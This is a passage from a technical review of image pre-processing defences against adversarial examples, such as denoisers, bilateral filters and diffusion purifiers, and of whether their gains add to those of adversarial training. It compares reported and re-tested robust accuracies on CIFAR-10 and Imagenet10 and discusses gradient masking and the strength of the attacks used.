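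$$L_{\text{class}} = -\log p_y - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k\Big)$$

The second term penalises a high probability on any single wrong class. If the correct class has a probability of 0.5, the term is 0.51 when the most likely wrong class has 0.4 and 0.11 when it has 0.1.

The second part, L_feat, is the squared difference between the classifier's features for the cleaned attacked image and for the cleaned clean image. It measures how much influence the attacker still has after cleaning. The third is a pixel loss, the Euclidean distance between the cleaned attacked image and the original. Together they give

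$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \alpha\,(1 - p_y^{\text{clean}})\,L_{\text{feat}} + \beta\,\|g(\tilde x) - x\|_2$$

with α = 5 and β = 3. The factor in brackets is large when the classifier is unsure of the clean image, so training concentrates on difficult cases. The classifier's weights stay fixed throughout.

JATP uses the same kind of network as NRP, so the difference between their scores mostly reflects how they were trained. With the first classifier, NRP scores 13.7% and JATP 41.7%. When Zhou and colleagues removed either the classification or the feature part of the loss, robustness fell sharply. Removing the pixel loss mainly made JATP less effective with classifiers it had not been trained with.

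Under AutoAttack, the TRADES classifier that JATP was trained with scores 44.1% alone and 43.3% with JATP. A pre-processor that returned every image unchanged would therefore do better than JATP. In exchange for the small loss of robustness, JATP raises clean accuracy slightly, from 82.4% to 83.7%.

In the joint version (JATP), Zhou and colleagues trained a pre-processor and a classifier together, then tested the pre-processor with the three classifiers in the table. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points with the first classifier and fell by 0.7 and 0.3 points with the others. If the test used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point, so these differences could be due to chance. JATP avoids the damage that other pre-processors do, but it hardly improves on adversarial training alone.

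### Other attacks on the whole system

Three years earlier, Athalye and Carlini had reduced HGD's accuracy to 0% using only ordinary PGD. HGD is differentiable and has no random component, so they ran the unmodified attack through the denoiser and classifier. The attack could also make the system output any class they chose. The classifier had only ordinary training, so its accuracy under attack would have been close to zero without HGD too. Their test shows that HGD doesn't protect against an informed attacker, but not whether it makes a robust classifier worse.

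They also reject the argument that HGD was only meant to stop attackers who are unaware of it. In earlier work, Carlini had helped define such attackers as an extremely weak test that some defences still failed.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues provide better independent evidence in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. They re-tested nine defences that run an optimisation or another iterative procedure on each image, five of which were added to an adversarially trained classifier. The results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

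| Defence | What it does to each image | Classifier alone | With defence, as first reported | With defence, re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AID-purifier | Changes pixels until a second network no longer rates the image as attacked | 49.3% | 52.7% | 43.8% |
| Wu and colleagues' method | Raises the summed loss over all classes | 63.0% | 65.7% | 61.0% |
| SODEF | Passes features through a layer designed to settle at stable points | 53.9% | 57.8% | 52.2% |
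| Mao and colleagues' method | Restores structure learned from unlabelled comparisons | 59.4% | 63.8% | 58.4% |
| Anti-adversary | Raises the classifier's confidence in its first answer | 66.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% |

None of the defences helped in the re-test, although each had first appeared to. AID-purifier showed the clearest loss, at 5.5 points. The others lost two points or less on 1,000 images, and any one of those losses could be chance. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tested SODEF independently with exact gradients and found a larger loss, from 53.7% to 49.3%. None of these defences is a one-pass denoiser like HGD, and SODEF changes features instead of pixels, but as with HGD, the attacker can exploit the added step.

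AID-purifier did better on SVHN, where it raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1% at 12/255. But the classifier was unusually weak. Croce, Gowal and colleagues say that standard adversarial training can produce one with more than 40% robust accuracy, so using a better classifier would have helped more.

Their work also shows that attacking the robust classifier and then cleaning the resulting images can make a defence look stronger than it is. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if it finds no harmful perturbation or if the classifier was already wrong, so most of the images it returns for a robust classifier are unchanged. SODEF scored 60.9% on these images, but 52.2% when Croce, Gowal and colleagues instead used the perturbations with the highest loss, whether or not they had fooled the classifier.

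### What an adaptive attack could do to a pixel-wise filter

No one appears to have published an adaptive test of a defence that predicts a kernel for each pixel, with or without adversarial training. Huang and colleagues computed their attacks without the filter.

A filter with fixed, positive weights that sum to 1 can't enlarge a perturbation, because the average of several changes is never larger than the largest of them. Predicted weights remove this protection. If the kernel depends on the attacked image, the filtered value at pixel p changes by

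$$\sum_{q} w_{p,q}(I+\delta)\,\delta_q \;+\; \sum_{q} \big[ w_{p,q}(I+\delta) - w_{p,q}(I) \big]\, I_q$$

The first sum is the part of the perturbation that passes through the filter. The second comes from the change in the kernel, and the attacker's limit ε does not bound it directly. For example, a pixel may lie at an edge between a dark area of value 0.2 and a light area of value 0.5. If the attacker makes the network average the wrong side, the pixel changes by 0.3, or about 76 grey levels, even if no input pixel has changed by more than 8. The change could be larger still if the weights are unrestricted, as they probably are in AdvFilter.

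It is an open question whether an attacker can control the kernels that precisely. The filter might do less damage than HGD, since in flat areas its output would stay close to the original value if the weights were positive and summed to 1. But the calculation gives no reason to expect filters to be safe just because they take weighted sums.

The most similar defence that has been tested is DISCO, which recomputes each pixel's colour from features in its neighbourhood. In Lee and Kim's tests on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 47.2% under an attack that used approximate gradients and 0% under one that used its true gradients, which agrees with Cao and colleagues' result. The classifier that DISCO protected had not been adversarially trained.

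### Noise before the denoiser

One reply to these results is that a denoiser can be part of a system with a mathematical guarantee, if the system first adds enough random noise. The method, called randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the winning class has a probability of at least p > 1/2, then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

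$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so p = 0.99 gives 2.33.

The guarantee holds because two nearby images become hard to distinguish once both contain enough noise, so any computation that follows must give similar answers for both. Denoised smoothing puts a denoiser between the noise and an ordinary classifier, which would otherwise make many mistakes on noisy images. An attacker who knows the denoiser completely still can't break the guarantee, because the denoiser is part of the computation that follows the noise. A poor denoiser lowers p and shrinks the guaranteed radius, but it doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

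Diffusion models suit this role because they learn to remove Gaussian noise. Yuezhang and Wei credit a 2023 paper by Carlini and colleagues with showing that a diffusion model used this way gives a non-trivial guarantee.

The guarantee covers a different set of perturbations from the attacks above. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 produces a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed radius is only 0.58, which covers every perturbation that changes each value by up to 2.7 grey levels. Covering 8 grey levels takes more noise, which makes the image harder to classify. The system must also classify many copies of each image. Denoised smoothing still refutes the claim that a denoiser always makes a system easier to attack, but a single pass through HGD or a filter has no such guarantee.

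### Diffusion purifiers under stronger attacks

DiffPure and similar methods also add noise before denoising, but they usually classify the result of a single random run. Their claimed robustness is based on tests against attacks instead of a proof. In 2022, the DiffPure paper reported 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255, which would have been a strong argument for purification.

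That figure depended on how the attacker computed gradients. Cleaning an image takes many steps, and storing all the intermediate results for a backward pass needs a lot of memory. The developers avoided this with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards and is only as accurate as its numerical solver. Lee and Kim instead computed gradients through a process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps.

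Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed gradients through the full process. Their attack saves each intermediate image and its noise, then recomputes one step at a time during the backward pass. In their measurements on an energy-based purifier, GPU memory use stayed constant as the number of steps grew, while computing time doubled. *ADBM* (2024) also built a stronger attack before proposing its own purifier. The table gives the results for DiffPure.

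| Evaluation | Gradients used by the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's developers, 2022 | Adjoint method | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Shortened process | 46.8% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | Improved adaptive attack | 45.8% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Exact, through every step | 42.8% |

The three later results are close together. Lee and Kim used 512 images and Du and colleagues used 510, so the last small drop may be due to chance. On 100 ImageNet photographs at 4/255, Du and colleagues measured 22% with a ResNet-50, compared with 40.9% in the original paper.

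Other purifiers lost more accuracy. In Lee and Kim's test, the accuracy of GDMP, which keeps its output close to the input, dropped from 75.6% to 24.1%. Du and colleagues tested a purifier that takes 1,500 noisy steps towards images that are likely under an energy-based model. Its reported accuracy was 54.9%, but an attack using exact gradients reduced the accuracy of a slightly modified version to 6.1%.

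An evaluation can also make a randomised defence look too weak. If the attacker gets many tries and the evaluator counts the first wrong answer as a success, some successes are due to an unlucky draw of the noise. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported 46.9% robust accuracy for DiffPure. Du and colleagues reran that attack, passed each final image through the purifier 50 times and combined the outputs, and got 61.6%. Their own attack reduced accuracy to 42.8% under the same procedure.

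Researchers still disagree about how much the attacker should know about the randomness. When Yuezhang and Wei gave the attacker the exact random numbers that a diffusion purifier would use, accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. Accuracy was 59.3% when the attacker didn't know the numbers and averaged over many draws instead (EoT). They cite a separate study that measured 16.8% with known randomness. In their view, only the accuracy that remains when the randomness is known is genuine robustness, and the rest comes from the attacker's difficulty in finding the right direction to perturb the image.

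A real attacker normally can't predict the random numbers, and Croce, Gowal and colleagues exclude that knowledge from their standard setting. The figures between 42% and 47% are therefore more relevant to an owner who can keep the random numbers secret. But they are weaker evidence, because an attack that averages over the noise better could lower them. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly also needs only one favourable draw.

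*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how much computation such tests require. A limited attack on a purifier with only nine steps took two days on two high-end GPUs. The attack started with 64 correctly classified images, and after 100 attack steps the estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1%, or nine images.

*PurSAMERE* (2026) reports that its new purifier is more robust than existing methods, but the main adaptive attacks in its evaluation use BPDA, which approximates the purifier's gradient. In Du and colleagues' tests, DiffPure's accuracy was 86.1% under BPDA, twice its accuracy under exact gradients. *NADD*, another new purifier, limits its diffusion process to 38 steps so that evaluators can compute the full gradient.

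*TARO* (2026) tests purifiers against DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth changes designed to look natural, without the usual per-pixel limit on their size. Two standard diffusion purifiers scored 0.0%, while TARO's own method reportedly held up much better. Diffusion models and averaging filters both have difficulty removing smooth patterns. Since the attack has no fixed ε, the result can't be compared directly with those at 8/255.

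DiffPure with an ordinary classifier has a robust accuracy of 42% to 47%, about the same as Zhou and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18, and a higher clean accuracy, around 90% compared with 82%. Its robust accuracy is well below that of the strongest adversarially trained classifiers in Croce, Gowal and colleagues' tests, which kept more than 60%. Lee and Kim used an ordinarily trained classifier, and Du and colleagues seem to have done the same, since their classifier's clean accuracy was 95.1%. Their results therefore do not show whether a diffusion purifier would strengthen or weaken a classifier that is already robust.

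## Whether the gains add up when both are trained together

A classifier trained by itself has never seen what an attacker can make a denoiser produce. It can learn to cope with those images if the pre-processor g is in place during adversarial training. The goal is then

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J\big(\phi_\theta(g(x+\delta)),\, y\big) \Big]$$

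Every training attack passes through the pre-processor g, and the classifier's weights θ adapt to the result. The pre-processor can be a fixed rule, such as a bilateral filter, or have its own weights, as in the joint version of JATP.

Several systems trained this way beat adversarial training alone in their developers' tests, but some of those gains disappeared under stronger attacks. The best recent result comes from random noise followed by repeated bilateral filtering, which adds between 1.6 and 6.5 percentage points when the attack averages over the noise. No published figures show that the gains add up.

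### A bilateral filter as the first layer

In *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks*, Ratzlaff and Li (2018) made a bilateral filter the first layer of a classifier. They expected the filter to remove perturbations that don't fit the structure of natural images, which are mostly smooth areas separated by edges. Their version is differentiable, so training can adjust its settings along with the classifier's weights, and an attacker can compute gradients through it.

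They trained the combined network on projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks and compared it with the published results of Mądry and colleagues:

| Dataset and system | Clean | Single-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, with bilateral filter | 87.1% | 55.2% | 50.4% |
| MNIST, adversarial training alone | 98.8% | 95.6% | 93.2% |
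| MNIST, with bilateral filter | 99.0% | 95.5% | 98.0% |

On CIFAR-10, at a strength of 8/255, the filter adds 4.8 points under PGD but nothing under the single-step attack. The MNIST results cast doubt on that gain, because the filtered network scores higher there under PGD (98.0%) than under the single-step attack (95.5%), although PGD should do at least as much damage. PGD evidently missed perturbations that the single-step attack found, and it may have missed some on CIFAR-10 too.

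Their ImageNet experiment shows the same problem more clearly. They put the filter in front of an ordinarily trained Inception v3 and computed attacks through both. At a strength of 1.0, where an attack should never fail, the single-step attack succeeded on 99.8% of images, but a ten-step attack on only 70.8%.

Ratzlaff and Li don't report how the filter performs on CIFAR-10 under PGD without adversarial training, so nobody can check whether the gains add up. They suspected that CIFAR-10 images are too small to have clear edges and expected the filter to work better on larger photographs.

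### Dropping pixels and rebuilding the image

Thermometer encoding also seemed to combine well with adversarial training until Athalye and colleagues attacked the combination with BPDA, which reduced its accuracy to 30%. In *ME-Net*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) later ran the same kind of attack for up to 1,000 steps, and accuracy fell to 12.3%. They were comparing the encoding with their own pre-processor, ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and then fills them in.

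Deleting pixels breaks up the attacker's pattern but also damages the picture. To repair it, ME-Net treats the image as a matrix, a table of numbers. In most CIFAR-10 images, fewer than five basic patterns of rows and columns account for 90% of the matrix's energy (the sum of its squared values), so a sample of the pixels is often enough to estimate the rest. One version of the repair step solves

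$$\min_{\hat M} \; \frac{1}{2} \sum_{(i,j) \in \Omega} \big(\hat M_{ij} - X_{ij}\big)^2 + \lambda \|\hat M\|_*$$

where X is the attacked image and Ω is the set of pixels that remain. The first term keeps the repaired image M̂ close to those pixels. The second is the nuclear norm, which favours images built from few patterns, and λ sets the balance. Each repaired pixel can therefore depend on the whole image, whereas a pixel-wise filter uses only a small neighbourhood.

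For training, Yang and colleagues made ten versions of each image, each with different pixels missing. They used BPDA wherever the pre-processor had no useful gradients. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for different numbers of attack steps.

| Network and defence | Clean | 7 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training alone | 79.4% | 47.2% | 45.6% | 45.1% | 45.0% |
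| ResNet-18, with ME-Net keeping 80–100% of pixels | 85.5% | 57.4% | 51.5% | 48.1% | 47.4% |
| ResNet-18, with ME-Net keeping 40–60% | 84.0% | 68.2% | 57.5% | 53.5% | 52.8% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training alone | 87.3% | 50.0% | 47.1% | 46.9% | 46.8% |
| Wide ResNet, with thermometer encoding | 89.9% | 59.4% | 34.9% | 18.4% | 12.3% |
| Wide ResNet, with ME-Net keeping 40–60% | 88.7% | 74.1% | 61.6% | 55.9% | 55.1% |

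Thermometer encoding looks nine points better than adversarial training alone under a seven-step attack, but is 34 points worse under a 1,000-step attack. ME-Net also loses much of its lead under longer attacks, but still leads by about eight points under the longest.

Even these figures don't show that the gains add up. With ordinary training, ME-Net scored 40.8% under a 1,000-step attack, and the undefended network scored 0%. The combination would have needed 85.8% to match the sum of the two separate gains, but it scored 52.8%. The result does support the weaker claim that the combination works better than either defence alone.

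However, adding ME-Net to adversarial training doesn't always improve accuracy. On MNIST, the best version of ME-Net scored 91.0%, compared with 91.6% for adversarial training alone. On SVHN, keeping 20–40% of the pixels raised accuracy from 47.1% to 69.4%, but keeping 80–100% lowered it to 34.3%.

Some of the gain may come from the extra training images rather than the cleaning. Yang and colleagues point out that adversarial training needs a lot of data and that removing different sets of pixels provides more of it. More varied training images could also explain why ME-Net raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to as much as 85.5%.

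ME-Net's developers also designed two attacks specifically for it, but these left accuracy at 62.5% and 74.7%, well above the 52.8% under ordinary BPDA. Attacks weaker than the standard one can't show that a defence is secure. Tramèr and colleagues later broke ME-Net along with twelve other defences, so the developers' figures are best read as upper limits.

### Noise followed by repeated filtering

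Stalder and colleagues add Gaussian noise to every colour value and then apply a bilateral filter many times. The noise has a variance of 0.032, so its standard deviation is about 0.18, or 46 grey levels. This is far more than the 8 grey levels an attacker is usually allowed.

The size of the noise helps explain why the system filters the image repeatedly. Two neighbouring pixels with the same true value typically differ by about 0.25 after the noise is added. The first filter has a range setting σ_r of 0.1, so it gives a neighbour with that difference only about 4% of the weight it would give an identical one. One pass therefore removes only part of the noise. Later passes use a σ_r of 0.05, and the system makes 50 to 100 passes at test time.

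In the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, which used small, ordinarily trained classifiers, the gain from combining the two defences was larger than the sum of their separate gains. The table shows how far this holds for other attacks and for Imagenet10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. All figures are gains in percentage points over the undefended classifier.

| Dataset and attack | Sum of separate gains | Noise, then filter | Filter, then noise |
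|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, single step | 25.8 | 30.4 | 27.3 |
| CIFAR-10, multi-step | 26.1 | 36.2 | 27.9 |
| CIFAR-10, averaging over noise | 12.8 | 18.7 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10, limited Euclidean length | 58.9 | 57.2 | 52.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 42.3 | 46.6 | 41.2 |
| Imagenet10, single step | 21.0 | 12.4 | 11.2 |
| Imagenet10, multi-step | 43.4 | 27.0 | 28.9 |
| Imagenet10, averaging over noise | 41.2 | 25.6 | 27.6 |

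(The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for a wrong classification while keeping the perturbation's Euclidean length small.)

On CIFAR-10, noise followed by filtering improves accuracy by more than the sum of the two defences' separate gains under four of the five attacks. On Imagenet10, it falls well short of that sum under every attack. Under the multi-step attack on Imagenet10, filtering alone raises accuracy from 10.9% to 27.0%, which fits Ratzlaff and Li's expectation about larger images, but it adds nothing to noise, which reaches 38.2% alone and 37.9% with filtering.

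Stalder and colleagues suggest that each method already works so well on Imagenet10 that there is little left to gain. That is hard to accept as the full explanation, because even if the gains had added up, accuracy would have been 54.3%, far below the clean accuracy of 86.6%.

### The same pre-processor with adversarial training

For their main experiment, Stalder and colleagues adversarially trained wide residual networks (WRNs) on CIFAR-10 and up to 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model. The numbers in a name such as WRN-28-10 give the network's depth and width. Ordinary AutoAttack is a suitable test for the networks without a pre-processor because they have no random component. For those with a pre-processor, the fairer test is the version that averages gradients over the noise, called expectation over transformation (EoT).

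| Network | Filter passes, training/test | Epochs | Synthetic images | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with EoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | none | 400 | 1 million | 87.4% | 58.3% | – |
| WRN-28-4 | 10/50 | 400 | 1 million | 86.3% | 67.2% | 62.4% |
| WRN-28-10 | none | 400 | 1 million | 89.0% | 61.6% | – |
| WRN-28-10 | 10/50 | 400 | 1 million | 87.7% | 68.6% | 63.7% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20/80 | 400 | 1 million | 88.2% | 69.6% | 67.2% |
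| WRN-28-10 | none | 2,400 | 20 million | 90.1% | 64.4% | – |
| WRN-28-10 | 20/80 | 2,400 | 20 million | 90.5% | 73.1% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12 (published) | none | 3,000 | 150 million | 93.0% | 71.4% | – |
| WRN-82-12 | 20/100 | 3,000 | 50 million | 90.1% | 74.3% | 73.0% |
| WRN-94-16 (published) | none | 10,000 | 500 million | 93.7% | 73.7% | – |

These results support the weaker claim, since the pre-processor raises robust accuracy in every comparison on the same network. For the WRN-28-10 with longer training, the gain is 8.7 points under ordinary AutoAttack and 6.5 points under EoT, and clean accuracy is also slightly higher.

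The largest network's lead over the published WRN-94-16 is much less certain. It is 0.6 points ahead under ordinary AutoAttack but 0.7 points behind under EoT. Stalder and colleagues present the ordinary AutoAttack result as a new best among methods that don't modify the network after training. If each test used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, a difference of that size is little more than one standard error, so the two systems are about equally robust. WRN-94-16, which has no pre-processor, has 3.6 points more clean accuracy.

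Changes to adversarial training itself have raised robustness far more than adding any pre-processor has. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 44.0% under AutoAttack, almost 30 points below the newer WRN-94-16, which is much larger and was trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images.

"Supralinear" in the title of Stalder and colleagues' paper describes the effect of combining noise with filtering. They don't show that the pre-processor's gain adds to that of adversarial training, because they don't report how an ordinarily trained WRN performs with the pre-processor. For the WRN-28-10 with longer training, the gains would add up under EoT only if the pre-processor's gain on its own were at most 6.5 points. With 50 filter passes, its gain on the smaller, ordinarily trained classifier was about 31 points, though under a different attack. This rough comparison suggests that the gains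 fall well short of adding up.

They also didn't adversarially train a network with only the noise or only the filter. The table therefore can't show whether filtering contributes anything.

### A saving in training cost

The clearest practical benefit may be that training needs less computation and data. The WRN-82-12 with the pre-processor roughly matched the WRN-94-16 using a third of the epochs, a tenth of the synthetic images and about 35% of the computation. The filters add almost no computation. Ten passes over a CIFAR-10 image take about 3.6 million arithmetic operations, compared with 52 billion for one pass through the WRN-82-12.

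Stalder and colleagues fitted a straight line to robust accuracy against the logarithm of training computation C:

$$A = a \log C + b$$

For the new networks with the pre-processor, a is 3.25 and b is 8.53, while for earlier networks without it, a is 4.21 and b is −14.98. According to these lines, networks with the pre-processor reach 65% accuracy with about a fifth of the usual computation, but need more than a third of it to reach 73.7%. The lines meet at about 88%, where the saving would disappear. This is a long extrapolation from few networks, and the slope for the new networks is uncertain by about 0.5. The fit also uses accuracy under ordinary AutoAttack, so the saving looks larger than it would under EoT.

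Stalder and colleagues acknowledge these diminishing returns. One explanation they give is that a large network with long training may learn to do something like the filtering itself, in which case the pre-processor would mainly speed up training. But longer training did not reduce the benefit for the WRN-28-10, whose gain under EoT was 5.6 points after 400 epochs and 6.5 after 2,400.

Comparisons with published networks are also slightly uncertain. When Stalder and colleagues used the published settings to train networks without the pre-processor, accuracy was a little lower than originally reported, and they could not find the cause. They suggest that using the exact original code might improve their own system too. The pre-processor could equally be compensating for whatever went wrong, in which case the gain over a properly trained network would be smaller.

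### How hard the attacks tried

The pre-processor's advantage grew when attacks were stronger than those used in training. Stalder and colleagues say some of this growth may be due to gradient masking, in which the filter gives the attack poor gradients without making the system harder to fool. They suspected this because the additional advantage did not appear under an attack they had designed to avoid gradient masking.

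That attack, TABPDA, leaves out the noise and computes perturbations for an image that has only been filtered. The stated reason is that the noise averages to zero, so the filtered image is the average output of the whole pre-processor. This would be true of a filter with fixed weights, but a bilateral filter's weights depend on the image, so noise changes them.

Without noise, a filter with a σ_r of 0.05 gives practically no weight to pixels across an edge between grey areas with values of 0.2 and 0.5. With the noise, a pixel from the other side comes within 0.05 of the centre pixel's value about 8% of the time, compared with 16% for a pixel from the same side. The filter then mixes the two areas, and the average result is blurrier than the filtered clean image. TABPDA therefore attacks a different image from the one the classifier usually receives.

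The Imagenet10 results suggest that TABPDA is also a weak attack. It left the undefended classifier with 16.1% accuracy, while the standard multi-step attack left 10.9%. Against noise and filtering combined, it left 39.0%, compared with 37.1% for the attack that averages over the noise. TABPDA runs for only ten steps, which may be too few. The pre-processor still improved adversarially trained networks under TABPDA. Stalder and colleagues take this as evidence that much of the gain is genuine, but results from an attack weaker than the standard ones are poor support for that conclusion.

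The averaging attack in the experiments with small classifiers was also limited, with 50 steps and only two noise draws averaged at each step. Even so, it reduced the best pre-processor's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 47.3% to 30.8%. Accuracy with a fast form of adversarial training, tested in the same way, fell only from 48.1% to 40.3%. Stalder and colleagues don't state the number of draws for AutoAttack with EoT, the main test of the adversarially trained networks.

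The same weakness could affect training. They write that gradient masking hinders the PGD attacks used to train their networks, and they propose training on attacks designed for the pre-processor. Tramèr and colleagues blamed weak training attacks for the failure of many earlier combinations. These networks may not have learned to resist attacks that get around the masking, but better training attacks could make the combination stronger.

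### Which perturbations the filter shrinks

Stalder and colleagues support the combination with a geometric theory. They consider all the images within a distance r of a clean image x that the classifier gets wrong but a person would still label correctly, and call the size of this set the adversarial volume. They then ask what shape the set would need to have, for a fixed volume, to be most dangerous to each defence.

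Their ideal filter g leaves clean images unchanged and shrinks every deviation from them. For a small perturbation δ,

$$g(x + \delta) \approx x + J\delta$$

where the matrix J contains the filter's derivatives. An attacker who wants the classifier to receive a perturbation a must therefore submit J⁻¹a, and

$$\|J^{-1}a\| \ge \frac{\|a\|}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

Here λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of J, the factor by which the filter scales the perturbation it shrinks least. If the filter halves every perturbation, λ_max is 0.5 and, for the same effect, the attacker needs a perturbation twice as large, which may exceed the limit.

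The most dangerous shape is then a thin filament of wrongly classified images that reaches almost to the clean image, because a very small perturbation can enter it even after shrinking. Stalder and colleagues derive a condition under which such an attack can succeed:

$$V_a > r\,(1 - \lambda_{\min})\, S$$

V_a is the adversarial volume, and S is the cross-section of the thinnest filament that the classifier's boundary can form. The condition uses λ_min, the factor for the perturbation that the filter shrinks most. An attacker can choose a perturbation that the filter shrinks less, so a system isn't necessarily safe when the condition fails, and a guarantee would have to use λ_max.

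For a bilateral filter, λ_max is at least 1, because the filter leaves a uniform shift in brightness unchanged, even after 100 passes. If the attacker brightens only one area surrounded by strong edges, the filter leaves that almost unchanged too, since it gives almost no weight to pixels across the edges. A photograph with many such areas gives the attacker many perturbations that the filter barely changes.

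The filter can enlarge a perturbation. Suppose a pixel of value 0.35 has four neighbours at 0.2 and four at 0.5, with σ_r = 0.1 and equal spatial weights. The filter returns 0.35. If the attacker raises the pixel to 0.36, the brighter neighbours gain weight and the darker ones lose it, so the filter returns 0.369, turning a change of 0.01 into one of 0.019. This can happen wherever a pixel lies between two areas of different brightness, although it never happens with the theory's ideal filter.

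### How far the noise moves an image

Noise easily moves an image out of a thin filament of wrongly classified images. In the theory, it is weakest when those images form a ball around the attacked one. Filters and noise would then complement each other, since each is weak against a different shape.

The noise is too large to fit this picture. On CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.18 moves an image a Euclidean distance of about 9.9, while the longest perturbation at 8/255 moves it only about 1.7, so the noise takes the image far outside any ball that fits within the attacker's limit. With these values, Stalder and colleagues' formula gives an attack at most about a 14% chance of surviving the noise. But in their experiment with noise alone, the attack reduced accuracy from 68.5% to 25.5%, which means the classifier got more than 60% of the images it could otherwise recognise wrong.

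The bound fails because it assumes there are hardly any wrongly classified images outside the attacker's limit. But the attack may push the image across a boundary with a large region of another class behind it. If that boundary is nearly flat, only movement straight towards or away from it matters. The noise spreads its distance of 9.9 over 3,072 directions, one for each colour value, so it typically moves the image by only 0.18 in any one of them. If the attack has pushed the image well past the boundary, the noise usually won't move it back across.

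The theory also does not settle whether to filter or add noise first. Filtering first should give more protection from the attack, but filtering last removes some of the added noise and should help accuracy on clean images. In the experiments, adding noise first was clearly better on CIFAR-10, while on Imagenet10 the two orders differed by no more than the variation between training runs.

Putting the noise first also makes the guarantee of randomised smoothing available, whether or not this theory holds, if the system takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the image. With this amount of noise and a winning probability of 0.99, the guaranteed radius would be about 0.42. That covers changes of up to 1.9 grey levels in every colour value, well below the 8 grey levels of the usual test.

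### A classifier that learns to ignore the noise

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues argued in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) that any random pre-processing step loses its protective effect as the classifier learns to ignore it. Developers train the classifier on randomly altered images to keep its clean accuracy high. If this training succeeds completely, the classifier gives the same answer whatever the random step does, so an attack works as well as it would without that step.

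A simple example illustrates this with a single number x instead of an image. The average of x is −1 for one class and +1 for the other, with a variance of 1, and the best classifier checks whether x is positive. The attacker can change x by up to ε. The defence adds Gaussian noise with an average of 1, which raises x by 1 on average. Retraining compensates by moving the classifier's threshold from 0 to 1, and a majority vote over many draws of the noise then removes its remaining effect.

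The results below follow from their formulas for ε = 0.5 and noise with a variance of 1.

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, before retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, after retraining | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, after retraining, with majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

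Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, which ignores inputs that were misclassified before the attack. On that measure, the noise helps at first, but retraining removes about half of the benefit and the majority vote removes the rest. The middle column shows robust accuracy in the usual sense, which the noise never improves because the extra mistakes it causes outnumber the attacks it stops.

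They found the same trade-off with images. One defence, BaRT, applies several randomly chosen transformations in a row. After they fine-tuned a ResNet-34 on images altered by up to six of these, clean accuracy rose above 90%, but attacks at 8/255 succeeded almost every time. Gaussian noise also protected the classifier less after fine-tuning, though the drop in robustness was smaller.

Their work also shows that averaging over the noise isn't always the most efficient way to attack. Against five defences that earlier researchers had broken with EoT, attacks without averaging succeeded on at least 96% of images when they took enough small steps. Averaging became clearly useful only with stronger randomness. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, an attack that averaged over ten draws for 100 steps reached its chosen wrong class on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps without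 averaging. At 0.25, taking more steps worked well. Stalder and colleagues used weaker noise, at 0.18, so much longer attacks would be a useful check on their results.

The objection doesn't settle what happens with adversarial training, because Gao and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers on randomly altered images, not attacked ones. They also distinguish between the robustness that adversarial training gives a classifier and the temporary effect of randomness. Training on attacked and noisy images together might produce a more robust classifier even if the noise no longer confuses the attacker.

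Two simple tests on Stalder and colleagues' trained networks would help to separate these effects. One is to attack the system with the noise switched off, and the other is to attack a majority vote over many noisy copies. If the WRN-28-10 kept its 70.9% accuracy in both, the benefit would come from what the classifier learned in training. If accuracy fell to the 64.4% of adversarial training alone, the gain would depend on random draws that the attacker can't predict.
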